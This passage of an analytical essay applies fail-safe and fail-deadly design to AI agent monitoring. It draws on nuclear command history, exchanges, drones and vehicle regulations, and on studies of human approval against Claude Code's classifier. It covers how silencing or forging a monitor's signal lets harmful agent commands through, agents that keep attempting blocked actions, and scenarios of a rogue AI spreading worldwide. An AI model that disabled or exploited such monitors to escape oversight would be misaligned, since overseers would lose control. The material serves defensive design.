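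Failing stale only partly carries over to AI monitoring. If an update corrupts the monitor's rules, the monitor can go back to the previous version and keep reviewing. If the monitor crashes, its old verdicts help little, because approval for one command doesn't show that the next is safe. Claude Code does reuse the classifier's approval of a network address, but only until new material enters the conversation.

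Switching to a backup monitor is often better than halting or continuing without one. Suppose the example company has a simpler model that would prevent 90% of the $500,000 loss. Running the agents under the backup costs about $980 per outage on average, roughly half the $2,000 cost of halting. The backup needs to run on separate servers, or the same fault may stop both. Claude Code has a limited version of this. If its usual classifier model is unavailable when a session first needs it, the session uses another model, but it doesn't switch again later.

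A monitor that has just recovered can also fail again when the waiting requests all arrive at once. Google had a fix in place within 40 minutes, but its systems restarted together and overloaded the infrastructure they relied on. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the overload took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve. If all 200 blocked agents retry every second, the example company's monitor will receive 200 requests a second when it restarts, five times its normal load. Each agent should instead wait a random time before retrying, and wait longer after each failed attempt.

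## When a lost signal triggers an action

Blocked agents can retry once the monitor recovers, so a mistaken halt mostly causes delay. Some systems respond to a lost signal by cancelling passwords, cutting network connections, erasing disks or, in the extreme case, launching weapons. Doing any of these by mistake can cause more damage than a real attack, so a lost signal alone rarely justifies them.

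### The threshold for acting

Suppose the example company is considering a rule that wipes every machine its agents run on whenever the monitor goes silent. The company can already halt the agents, so it should ask what wiping would add. Two new estimates are needed, alongside q, the probability that the silence hides real danger:

- B is the extra loss that acting prevents, compared with halting, if the danger is real.
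- D is the damage that acting does if there is no danger.

On average, acting saves q × B and costs (1 − q) × D. The saving is larger when:

q > D/(B + D)

If an intruder has planted programs on the machines, those programs keep running after the agents are halted, and wiping the machines might save another $300,000. If the monitor has only crashed, wiping destroys $1 million of unfinished work. Wiping is therefore worthwhile only if q is above $1 million/$1.3 million, or 77%, whereas the threshold for halting was 0.4%. The company's record of outages supports a q of only 2%, so each wipe would on average save $6,000 and destroy $980,000 of work.

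To raise q from 2% (odds of 1 to 50) to the required 77% (odds of 10 to 3), the company needs further evidence that is about 167 times as likely during an attack as during a harmless outage. A separate intrusion sensor might detect 90% of attacks and give a false alarm in 1% of harmless outages. Its alarm would then be 90 times as likely during an attack, which would raise q to 64%, still too low. Halving the sensor's false alarms would raise q to 78%, barely enough.

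Waiting two minutes helps more, though it also gives a real intruder that extra time. Most harmless outages end within two minutes, so q is already about 17% by then, and an alarm from the original sensor raises it to 95%. This assumes that the sensor is no more prone to false alarms in long outages than in short ones.

### The night of 24 November 1961

The US military faced a similar problem in the Cold War. At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers, lost contact with its early-warning radar in Greenland. Staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado, but that line was dead too. A surprise attack might well have begun with the destruction of both sites.

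According to *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington newspaper report (Fryklund, 1962), SAC commander General Thomas Power then ordered the bombers on alert to taxi to their runways and be ready to take off. Contact returned after about four minutes, but the bombers kept moving as a precaution. Within 12½ minutes of the order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off.

Two dead lines seemed like strong evidence because backup circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. However, the backups all ran through one point, and the fault occurred there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), drawing on a history by Eric Schlosser, traces the fault to a single AT&T switch in Colorado. AT&T had assured the government that the circuits were redundant. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* gives the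 same date and reports that every link between the two headquarters went dead.

A shared fault makes both lines much more likely to go silent together. Suppose each line is down 0.1% of the time. If the lines fail independently, both are down together 0.0001% of the time. If they also share a switch that is down 0.01% of the time, the total time both are silent is about 100 times as long, and almost all of it is harmless.

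The accounts differ on how the alert ended. Fryklund wrote that the lines came back, while the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that a US bomber circling over Greenland reached the radar station by radio. If the second account is right, the alert ended because the bomber could contact the station without using the lines.

Power's order was reasonable even though the evidence was weak. Moving bombers to a runway would do little damage if the alarm was false and could save much of the force if it was real. But an alert still carries risk, because the other side may notice it. According to the National Security Archive, reports of a later false alarm, in November 1979, worried Soviet leaders enough that they complained to Washington.

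### Bombers that turned back

Fryklund wrote that even if Power had sent the bombers towards the Soviet Union, they would have turned around unless they received another order to proceed. That would have given leaders at least two hours to check the alarm. Under this rule a lost signal ends the attack, much as a lapsed lease ends an agent's permission. But an enemy could also prevent a justified attack by cutting communications.

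According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missiles cannot be recalled after launch and carry no self-destruct mechanism, so the decision to launch has to be right the first time.

Missile crews also lose contact for ordinary reasons. In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour because somebody had installed a circuit card badly. The missiles stayed in their silos, but a rule to launch them when contact was lost could have turned a maintenance error into a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, noted that the outage was still risky because the crews could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorised launch.

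### Letters of last resort

Britain has a plan in case its four nuclear-missile submarines permanently lose contact with the government. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the submarines' commanders, and each submarine carries its copy in a safe. A commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government opens the letter and follows it. To decide whether this has happened, commanders reportedly check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

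The letters are secret, but the reported options include retaliating, holding fire, placing the submarine under an ally's command and leaving the decision to the commander. A lost signal therefore leads the commander to a letter that may forbid a launch. An enemy can't know what the letter says, so the threat of retaliation remains even if the prime minister has decided against it.

A submarine commander also has hours or days to try other radio channels without losing the ability to respond, because submarines at sea are hard for an enemy to find.

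### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a more automated system called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand, which entered service in January 1985. If the leadership died in an attack, Perimeter could launch a rocket that broadcast firing orders in flight to the country's remaining missiles.

Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described several conditions that had to hold first:

1. A high official had switched the system on during a crisis.
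2. Ground sensors for tremors, radiation and air pressure indicated that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet territory.
3. The communication links to the General Staff had gone dead.

If the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that somebody was alive to give the order. If all three conditions held, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who decided what to do.

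Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic it was. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would automatically launch every missile. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the same year that the Soviets had rejected automatic triggers as too dangerous. More recent accounts mostly agree with Yarynich that people make the final decision.

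On Yarynich's account, silence alone was not enough to trigger action. The 1961 outage would have met the third condition but not the second, because no sensor would have registered an explosion. A single event could still affect both the sensors and the communication links. A large earthquake, for example, could shake the ground and cut the cables, although it would not produce radiation.

### The argument for a fail-deadly deterrent

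The case for such systems rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. It has five premises:

1. A country attacks only if it expects to gain more than it loses.
2. By striking first at the other side's leaders and communications, it might hope to escape retaliation.
3. A system that retaliates even when the leaders are dead removes that hope.
4. The attacker knows about the system and believes that it works.
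5. The attacks it prevents outweigh the risk that it launches by mistake.

The first premise is the standard account of deterrence, which *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* also gives. That account covers deliberate attacks, but deterrence offers no protection against a war that starts because somebody misreads a radar screen. Faster retaliation makes such a war more likely.

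The second premise became more plausible as missiles grew faster and more accurate. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that a 1950s bomber would have taken hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile would take about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile about 15.

But retaliation can satisfy the third premise without being automatic. *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963* (Berger, 1964), an official Air Force history, describes a study group that considered the problem in 1960. The group thought that relying on quick reactions to warnings was too risky, because the Air Force might receive no warning or might retaliate on a false alarm. It preferred a command system that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to make a snap judgment. In February 1961 SAC began keeping a command post in the air at all times,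 with a general aboard who could take over if SAC's headquarters near Omaha was destroyed.

The fourth premise rules out secrecy, because a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, even if it can still launch a devastating retaliation after an attack. Power understood this and was irritated when Washington limited what he could reveal about his armed airborne bombers, according to a history by the Strategic Air Command (1991). The Soviet Union didn't announce Perimeter, and former officials began to discuss it openly only in the early 1990s.

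Yarynich offered a reason to build Perimeter anyway. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. Without it, the leader might have felt forced to launch before the missiles arrived. This is the best argument for Perimeter, because the system could have reduced the risk of accidental war. Perimeter may well be safer than launching on a warning, but a country whose submarines can survive a first strike has less reason to use either.

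The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose a country faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack on its leadership, and a fail-deadly system would halve that chance. If a mistaken launch would be just as destructive, the system does more good than harm only if it launches by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. No test can demonstrate such a record. The US warning system falsely indicated a Soviet attack on 9 November 1979, 3 June 1980 and 6 June 1980, though further checks caught the error each time. A training tape in a live computer caused the first false alarm, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and a failed chip caused the other two.

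Sometimes the last check has been one person's judgment. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five incoming US missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The satellite was in working order. The procedures required the officer on duty to report an attack, and software written to follow them would have done so. The officer instead reported a false alarm, partly because the United States seemed unlikely to start a war with only five missiles.

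Retaliation is also open to a moral objection: once the missiles have landed, deterrence has failed, and retaliating kills millions of people without saving the victims of the first attack. A leader might sincerely threaten to retaliate and still refuse to do it. A fully automatic system removes that choice, which makes the threat more believable but the outcome worse if deterrence fails.

### An American "dead hand"

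In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system of its own. They argued that new weapons, such as hypersonic cruise missiles, might leave a president no more than six minutes to decide how to respond. The president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would then detect an attack, select one of these responses and direct the forces to carry it out. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summarised the idea as giving AI control of the launch button.

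Their system would go beyond a dead-man switch because its own assessment of the incoming attack would trigger it. They also set out three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and weapons stationed close enough to put adversaries under the same time pressure. They acknowledged that AI has failed many times and that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go.

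In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputed both the problem and the solution. Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades, and missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

O'Brien's objection to the technology is stronger. A war would damage the satellites, radars and cables that supply the system with data, and an enemy would feed it false information beforehand. If the system treats missing data as a sign of attack, an ordinary fault could start a war. If it tolerates missing data, it may fail to respond to the attack it was built for, making it no better than the people it replaces. O'Brien recommended letters of last resort, mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can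 refuel in flight, all of which give people more time to decide.

Governments have since moved closer to O'Brien's position, at least in public. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty, and neither prevents AI from analysing warning data, so a faulty analysis could still mislead the person who decides.

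### Traders and drones

Acting on a lost signal sometimes works well. Many financial exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which withdraws a trader's open orders if the trader's computer loses its connection. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, for example, lets a trading program start a countdown that cancels all its orders at zero. Kraken suggests a 60-second countdown that the program resets every 15 to 30 seconds.

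Suppose a trading firm has orders to buy 100,000 shares at $50 when its connection drops, and the price then falls to $48. Other traders can sell the firm all 100,000 shares at $50, and it loses $200,000. If the exchange cancels the orders and the price doesn't move, the firm loses perhaps $500 of business before it reconnects and enters them again. With B at $200,000 and D at $500, cancelling is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fall is above about 0.25%.

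The exchange enforces cancel-on-disconnect, so it works even if the firm's computers are dead. Cancelling can still hurt the firm if one of the orders was meant to limit a loss, such as an instruction to sell once the price falls below $45. The firm would want to exempt that order. The rule doesn't sell shares the firm already owns. Selling them automatically would be much riskier, because a sale at a bad price is hard to undo.

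A drone that loses its control signal has to act, because if it hovers until its battery runs out, it will fall on whatever is below it. Many consumer drones therefore climb to a preset height, fly back to their take-off point and land. If the signal returns on the way, the pilot can take over again.

Returning home after losing the signal works only if the drone's stored route is still correct. If the drone took off from a moving boat, it will return to open water. The return can also fail to start. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

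### Weapons that lose contact

Armed drones that lose contact need a rule for their weapons as well as their flight path. The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets policy on autonomy in weapons, included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If such a weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact, it was not allowed to select and attack new targets on its own.

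After the link fails, the weapon may still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected, but losing contact gives it no additional authority. The directive, which the department reissued in 2023, also requires a weapon to break off an attack or request operator input before continuing if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended.

The same principle would suit AI agents. If the monitor's signal is lost, an agent might finish a command the monitor has just approved, but the loss should never give the agent a new tool or a password with broader access. A company could easily break this rule by accident, for instance by giving a repair agent administrator access whenever the monitor is down.

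### When action is defensible

The formula suggests four conditions for acting on silence, two of which lower the threshold and two of which raise q.

- **A mistake is reversible or does little harm.** This keeps D small, as with cancelled orders or bombers on a runway.
- **Delay would be fatal.** B counts only what acting now saves, compared with halting and asking somebody. If five minutes' delay would change nothing, B is close to zero.
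- **Silence is rarely innocent.** A signal that drops out every week for dull reasons can't support a drastic response.
- **An independent channel confirms the danger.** It must share no cable, server or software with the signal that was lost.

An action doesn't always need to meet all four conditions. Exchanges cancel traders' orders when a connection drops, without confirming anything first, even though connections drop often. This is acceptable because a mistaken cancellation does little harm. When a mistake would cause large and permanent damage, the other three conditions all have to hold. Even then, a person should make the decision if there is time to reach one, because confirming evidence can be wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

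Deterrence gives little reason to relax these conditions for AI monitoring. The threat of an automatic response doesn't prevent a server from crashing, and an intruder loses little when a company wipes its own machines.

### Automated responses to AI incidents

The example company can now compare some responses to a silent monitor. These figures are invented, but the differences between them are realistic:

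| Response | Extra loss prevented (B) | Damage if mistaken (D) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agents' keys | $100,000 | $5,000 | 4.8% |
| Cut the agents' network off from the internet | $150,000 | $50,000 | 25% |
| Wipe the agents' machines | $300,000 | $1 million | 77% |
| Attack the suspected intruder's computers | $50,000 | $5 million | 99% |

When the monitor first goes silent, q is only 2%, which is too low to justify revoking keys, the secret codes that let agents use other software. After two minutes q is 17%, so the system could revoke them automatically. New keys take minutes to issue, so a mistaken revocation does little harm, provided the account that reverses half-finished changes keeps its key.

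Cutting off the network requires more evidence. The company should wait when q is 17%, but an alarm from the intrusion sensor would justify the cut even in the first seconds, because it raises q to 64%. The cut should leave the engineers' own access intact and either expire after a set time or be reversible with a simple manual switch.

Deleting data is almost never a good automatic response. It can't be undone without backups, and it destroys the logs needed to find out what happened. The company could instead disconnect the machines and preserve their disks, and an engineer could still wipe them the next day. If disconnecting the machines prevents $280,000 of the $300,000 loss, wiping adds only $20,000 of benefit, and the threshold for wiping rises to 98%.

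A counter-attack fails every condition. Intruders often work through computers that belong to other people, so the company could damage an innocent hospital or university, and might well break the law. Identifying the source also takes time. In *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise by the US research institute RAND, participants played senior officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. According to RAND, they did not learn until about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need before any international response. An automatic counter-attack would have to act within minutes on far less information.

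### Emergency measures against a rogue AI

Some proposed responses would affect whole countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States might attempt alone if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened human survival. The study found none of the three reliable, even though it assumed that officials had already established the danger, so q was close to 100%.

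The first was to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, including those in data centres, but the pulses could severely damage the power grid. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

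The second was to shut down the internet. One method targets the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for up to a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be even harder because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Any shutdown would also disrupt the hospitals, banks and emergency services that people would need, and it would only contain the AI.

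The third option was to release another AI program to take over the rogue system's computing resources or hunt it down. Vermeer considered this more promising but highly speculative. The new program might lose to an unrestricted rogue AI if it were tightly restricted, but could itself go rogue if it were not. A built-in off switch could also be a weakness if the rogue AI found it.

For all three, B may be zero or negative, because the response could hurt people's ability to fight back more than it hurts the AI. In that case no level of certainty justifies acting, and no government should trigger such a response automatically. Vermeer suggests that cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably do less harm where officials can identify specific targets. Such local measures work quickly only if officials have agreed beforehand who can order them, and Vermeer recommends making those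 arrangements with other countries before a crisis.

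## Alerting people, and what happens if nobody answers

A company that runs AI agents also needs to agree in advance who decides in an emergency. The example company's only on-call engineer may be asleep when an alert arrives. An escalation ladder sets out who receives each alert, how long they have to respond, who is alerted next, and what the system does if nobody responds.

### An escalation ladder

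Suppose the company adds a second engineer and a manager to the rota. Its ladder could look like this:

| Severity | First recipient | Time to acknowledge | Next recipient | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: one agent has stopped responding | The team's task list | One working day | Team manager | The agent stays paused |
| Medium: the monitor's catch rate on planted cases has fallen to 70% | On-call engineer | 5 minutes | Second engineer, then the manager, with 5 minutes each | All agents become read-only |
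| High: an agent is copying customer data to an unknown server | All three at once | 5 minutes | Head of security | Other agents on the same task lose their network access |

For a high-severity alert, the system shuts down the offending agent before contacting anyone, so the escalation ladder affects only what happens to the other agents. For a medium-severity alert, the agents keep working while the system contacts one person after another. The agents take about 36,000 actions in 15 minutes, which is tolerable only because the monitor still catches most problems.

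Acknowledging an alert usually stops it from escalating to the next person. If an engineer taps "acknowledge" and falls back asleep, nobody is dealing with the problem. A second timer can prevent this by escalating the alert if the engineer hasn't made a decision within, say, ten minutes.

### The chance that everyone is silent

Suppose each of the three people has an 80% chance of answering within 5 minutes. If they respond independently, the chance that nobody answers within 15 minutes is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With two alerts a week, that would happen less than once a year on average.

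But the three may all be asleep or in the same meeting, or their phones may use the same failed network. If shared causes like these make all three unreachable for 5% of alerts, and each person still answers 80% of alerts overall, the chance that nobody answers rises to about 5.4%, or between five and six times a year. Adding a fourth person affected by the same causes would reduce it only to 5.1%, while adding someone in another time zone whom those causes don't affect would reduce it to about 1.1%.

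Alerting all three people at once shortens the wait from 15 minutes to 5 without changing the chance that nobody answers. However, it disturbs three people every time, compared with an average of 1.24 if the system contacts them in turn. Each may also assume that one of the others is handling it, so the system should name one person as responsible and show the others whether that person has responded.

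### Refusal, consent or waiting

When the system asks a person to approve an action and gets no reply, it can treat the silence as refusal, as consent or as a reason to wait. UN Regulation 171 uses the first two for cars that help with steering and braking while the driver supervises. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, says a car may propose a manoeuvre such as a lane change but must not begin it unless the driver confirms.

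Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode also treats silence as refusal. According to Anthropic, it rejects every action that would normally require a person's approval and runs only actions the user has allowed in advance and read-only commands. This default suits actions that are hard to undo and can be delayed with little harm, such as deleting a database table.

Regulation 171 also covers manoeuvres that the car starts itself after notifying the driver, where possible at least 3 seconds ahead. If the driver does nothing, the car goes ahead. Regulators have been cautious about these manoeuvres. The original version left the detailed requirements for them blank, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records a later supplement that removed references to them to avoid misinterpretation. A separate series of amendments, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2024), introduced provisions for them.

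Treating silence as consent makes sense when the action is easy to reverse, or when doing nothing would cause more harm. If the two-minute table switch in the database migration stalls, the system could tell the engineer that it will return to the old table in 60 seconds unless they object.

But silence from somebody who never saw the message is not consent. Regulation 171 addresses this by forbidding a car to start a manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged. A company could similarly require a sign that the engineer is at the keyboard before it counts silence as agreement. If the action must go ahead even when the engineer is asleep, the company should call it automatic and justify it as such.

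Waiting is best when the paused state stays harmless and the question will still matter later. If an engineer approves at 8 a.m. a request that an agent made at 1 a.m., the system should check that the request still makes sense before acting on it. Similarly, under Regulation 171, a manoeuvre that the driver has confirmed can't start unless the path is clear and the reason for it still exists. Each request also needs an expiry time, after which the system refuses it.

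### Takeover requests in automated cars

Another UN rule, Regulation 157, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane but sometimes need a person to take over. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the rules, sets out what happens if the driver doesn't respond:

1. The car demands that the driver take over, and keeps driving in the meantime.
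2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the demand more insistent.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. It stays where it is, with its hazard lights on, until a person drives it away.

The car may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. Before a foreseeable event, it has to make the demand early enough to stop in time if the driver never responds. At the top permitted speed of 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop, so it has to make the demand at least 520 metres ahead.

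The car also checks that a driver is available before it needs one. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it demands a takeover. Unlike the Tangara's pedal, the car also tests for attention, so grabbing the steering wheel ends the demand only if the car confirms that the driver is, for instance, looking at the road.

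Regulation 157 sets a minimum wait because the driver may have been doing something else and needs time to understand the traffic. Regulation 171 sets a maximum because the driver is supposed to be watching throughout. A driver who looks away gets a warning within 5 seconds and a stronger one within another 3. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car must begin a safe stop within another 10 seconds, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. An engineer at home is like the driver under Regulation 157, and somebody supervising an agent on screen is like the driver under Regulation 171.

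The example company could copy the availability check. Before starting the migration at 1 a.m., the system could prompt the engineer to confirm they are awake, and postpone the job if the engineer doesn't reply.

The 10-second wait is harder to copy because an engineer may need several minutes to wake up and read the alert. The car's sensors still monitor the road during the wait, but an agent whose monitor has crashed is working unwatched. The company should therefore restrict the agent as soon as the alert goes out.

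### People who approve almost everything

An answer is useful only if the person has considered the question. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared human approval with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving it did no harm.

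The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

The human testers would also have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

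Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in people using it. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than engineers protecting their own systems. The published results omit how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the classifier separately and found that, after improvements, it missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. That supports the classifier's score but not the low human score, which still needs an independent test.

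Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

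In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But many users also try to avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

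This is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each alert when they receive many, most of them harmless. Reid and colleagues list a related risk of systems with several agents, in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. If the example company asked its engineer about 1% of its agents' actions, they would receive 24 requests a minute. In just over two minutes, the engineer would pass 50 requests, the point at which the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

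### After three blocks or twenty

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total resets only after it reaches 20. Users can't change either limit.

The limit of three catches an agent that is stuck or keeps trying to do something forbidden, while the limit of 20 catches one whose blocked actions are spread among ordinary ones. The limit of 20 also catches a harmless agent that works for long enough. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of its actions, an agent working at the example company's pace would reach 20 blocks in just under three hours. Across 200 agents, that would produce about 72 requests an hour, enough to cause alert fatigue again.

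Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action, so after 20 blocks, one careless click can let the agent run up another 20 before anybody has to look again. The user would make a better decision with a list of all 20 blocked actions, because a pattern may be obvious even if the latest command looks harmless.

An unattended run usually carries on without the blocked action, even after it reaches a limit. This is sensible if the agent tried to install a forbidden package and can work without it. But an agent that keeps trying to reach a customer database could continue all night. The company could have its gateway alert the on-call engineer when the agent reaches the limit, and pause the agent if nobody answers.

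### A stop button that nobody presses

People can also fail to act when the danger is visible and the control is within reach. The riders who passed the trapped man at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026 had a marked stop button beside them. The transit authority said in a statement, quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, that anyone can press the red buttons at the top and bottom of an escalator in an emergency.

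Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the man fell. Perez reports that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m. So at least some riders were willing to help, but none used the stop button.

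Perez also cites a study that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, so the behaviour at Davis was unusual. In a later accident at the same station, the person ahead of a trapped rider pressed the emergency stop, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The trapped rider injured a hand.

Training and authority don't remove the problem. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't stable by a set height, for example because it is descending too fast. Pilots know the rule and practise abandoning landings, yet they continue most unstable approaches to a landing. Most of those landings end safely, which makes it easier to continue the next time, while abandoning one burns fuel and delays the passengers. An engineer ten minutes from the end of a long migration has a similar reason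 to ignore a warning.

If people hesitate, what the agents do therefore depends on the default. They keep running if somebody has to press a button to stop them, but stay paused if a warning pauses them automatically and a person has to approve resuming. Regulation 157 takes the second approach, since the car stops if the driver does nothing. This approach is more disruptive when warnings are often false, so it suits risky tasks better than routine ones.

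### Fewer, weightier questions

These results are a problem for any safety design whose last step is to ask a human, because an engineer who answers every alert within a minute can still approve nearly everything. In that case, the 0.8% chance that nobody on the ladder answers would matter much less than the 86% of dangerous commands that the testers let through.

People seem to answer better when they get fewer and more important questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. A plan shows what the agent intends to achieve, which a person can often judge better than an isolated command.

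The 39% figure suggests that users read plans, which they must do to catch a dangerous one. It doesn't show how often they catch dangerous plans, because users reject a plan by picking "keep planning" and describing what to change, and many may only be asking for a different feature. Measuring the catch rate would take a study like Anthropic's with a harmful step hidden in the plan.

Plans also take time to review. If each of the 200 agents produced one plan a day and each plan took three minutes to read, the engineer would need ten hours a day. Reviewing only the 20 plans that affect production systems would take one hour. The monitor could check individual commands, and the gateway could block any that fall outside the approved plan.

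Anthropic divides the work similarly, recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To go ahead, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

The wording of a request can help too. People are likely to answer "Allow this command?" with a quick yes. A better request for the migration would state that the command permanently deletes the old table, that 3.6 million records exist nowhere else, and that the table will stay in place if nobody answers by 9 a.m. An engineer who reads this at 1:20 a.m. can safely leave it unanswered overnight.

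## How outside attackers can exploit the defaults

In the migration example, the monitor failed by accident at 1:20 a.m. An attacker could silence it on purpose, at an hour when the engineer is asleep and an agent is partway through a risky task. What the attacker gains depends on the default:

- If the system fails open, disabling the monitor lets harmful commands through. The attacker no longer needs a command that can fool the monitor.
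- If the system fails closed, causing a false trip stops the company's work. Accounts that lock after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, because anyone who knows the username can lock out the owner.
- If the system is fail-deadly, faking silence makes the company harm itself. Under a rule to wipe every machine when the monitor goes silent, blocking a few heartbeats could destroy $1 million of work without the attacker breaking into a single machine.

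### Forged stop signals on railways

A radio command called radio-stop triggers the emergency brakes on Polish trains. In 2023, an attack using this command disrupted more than 20 trains, according to ODNI's *Safeguarding Rail Infrastructure During Mass Gatherings*, a US intelligence bulletin. The command is easy to imitate, according to Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*, which cites Wired. Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over signals sent on the weekend of the attack, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). A Polish official linked such attacks to Russia, but a prank was more likely according to a cybersecurity website.

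Taiwan's high-speed railway had more protection, but a student still sent it a false alarm at 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026. The control centre's system automatically passed the alarm to nearby trains, and four drivers braked by hand, according to the Taiwanese news report *高鐵通訊系統遭入侵釀列車急煞 檢方起訴男大生求刑2年* (吳, 2026). The delays added up to 48 minutes. Prosecutors later said the student's motive was curiosity about radio technology.

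A legislator quoted by Taipei Times (2026) said the student had cracked seven layers of verification. According to The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains*, the railway hadn't changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years. Several layers of checking add little protection if an attacker has had years to learn the keys they rely on.

Train drivers are right to brake for an alarm, since it could mean a blocked track, but this lets an attacker stop trains by forging one. A fail-closed AI system has the same problem, because attackers have a reason to forge any signal that reliably stops its agents.

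### Triton

In 2017, attackers tried to disable the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East while the plant kept running. These controllers are separate computers that shut down the process when conditions become dangerous. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network to the plant's control network and then to the safety controllers. They then installed malware now known as Triton.

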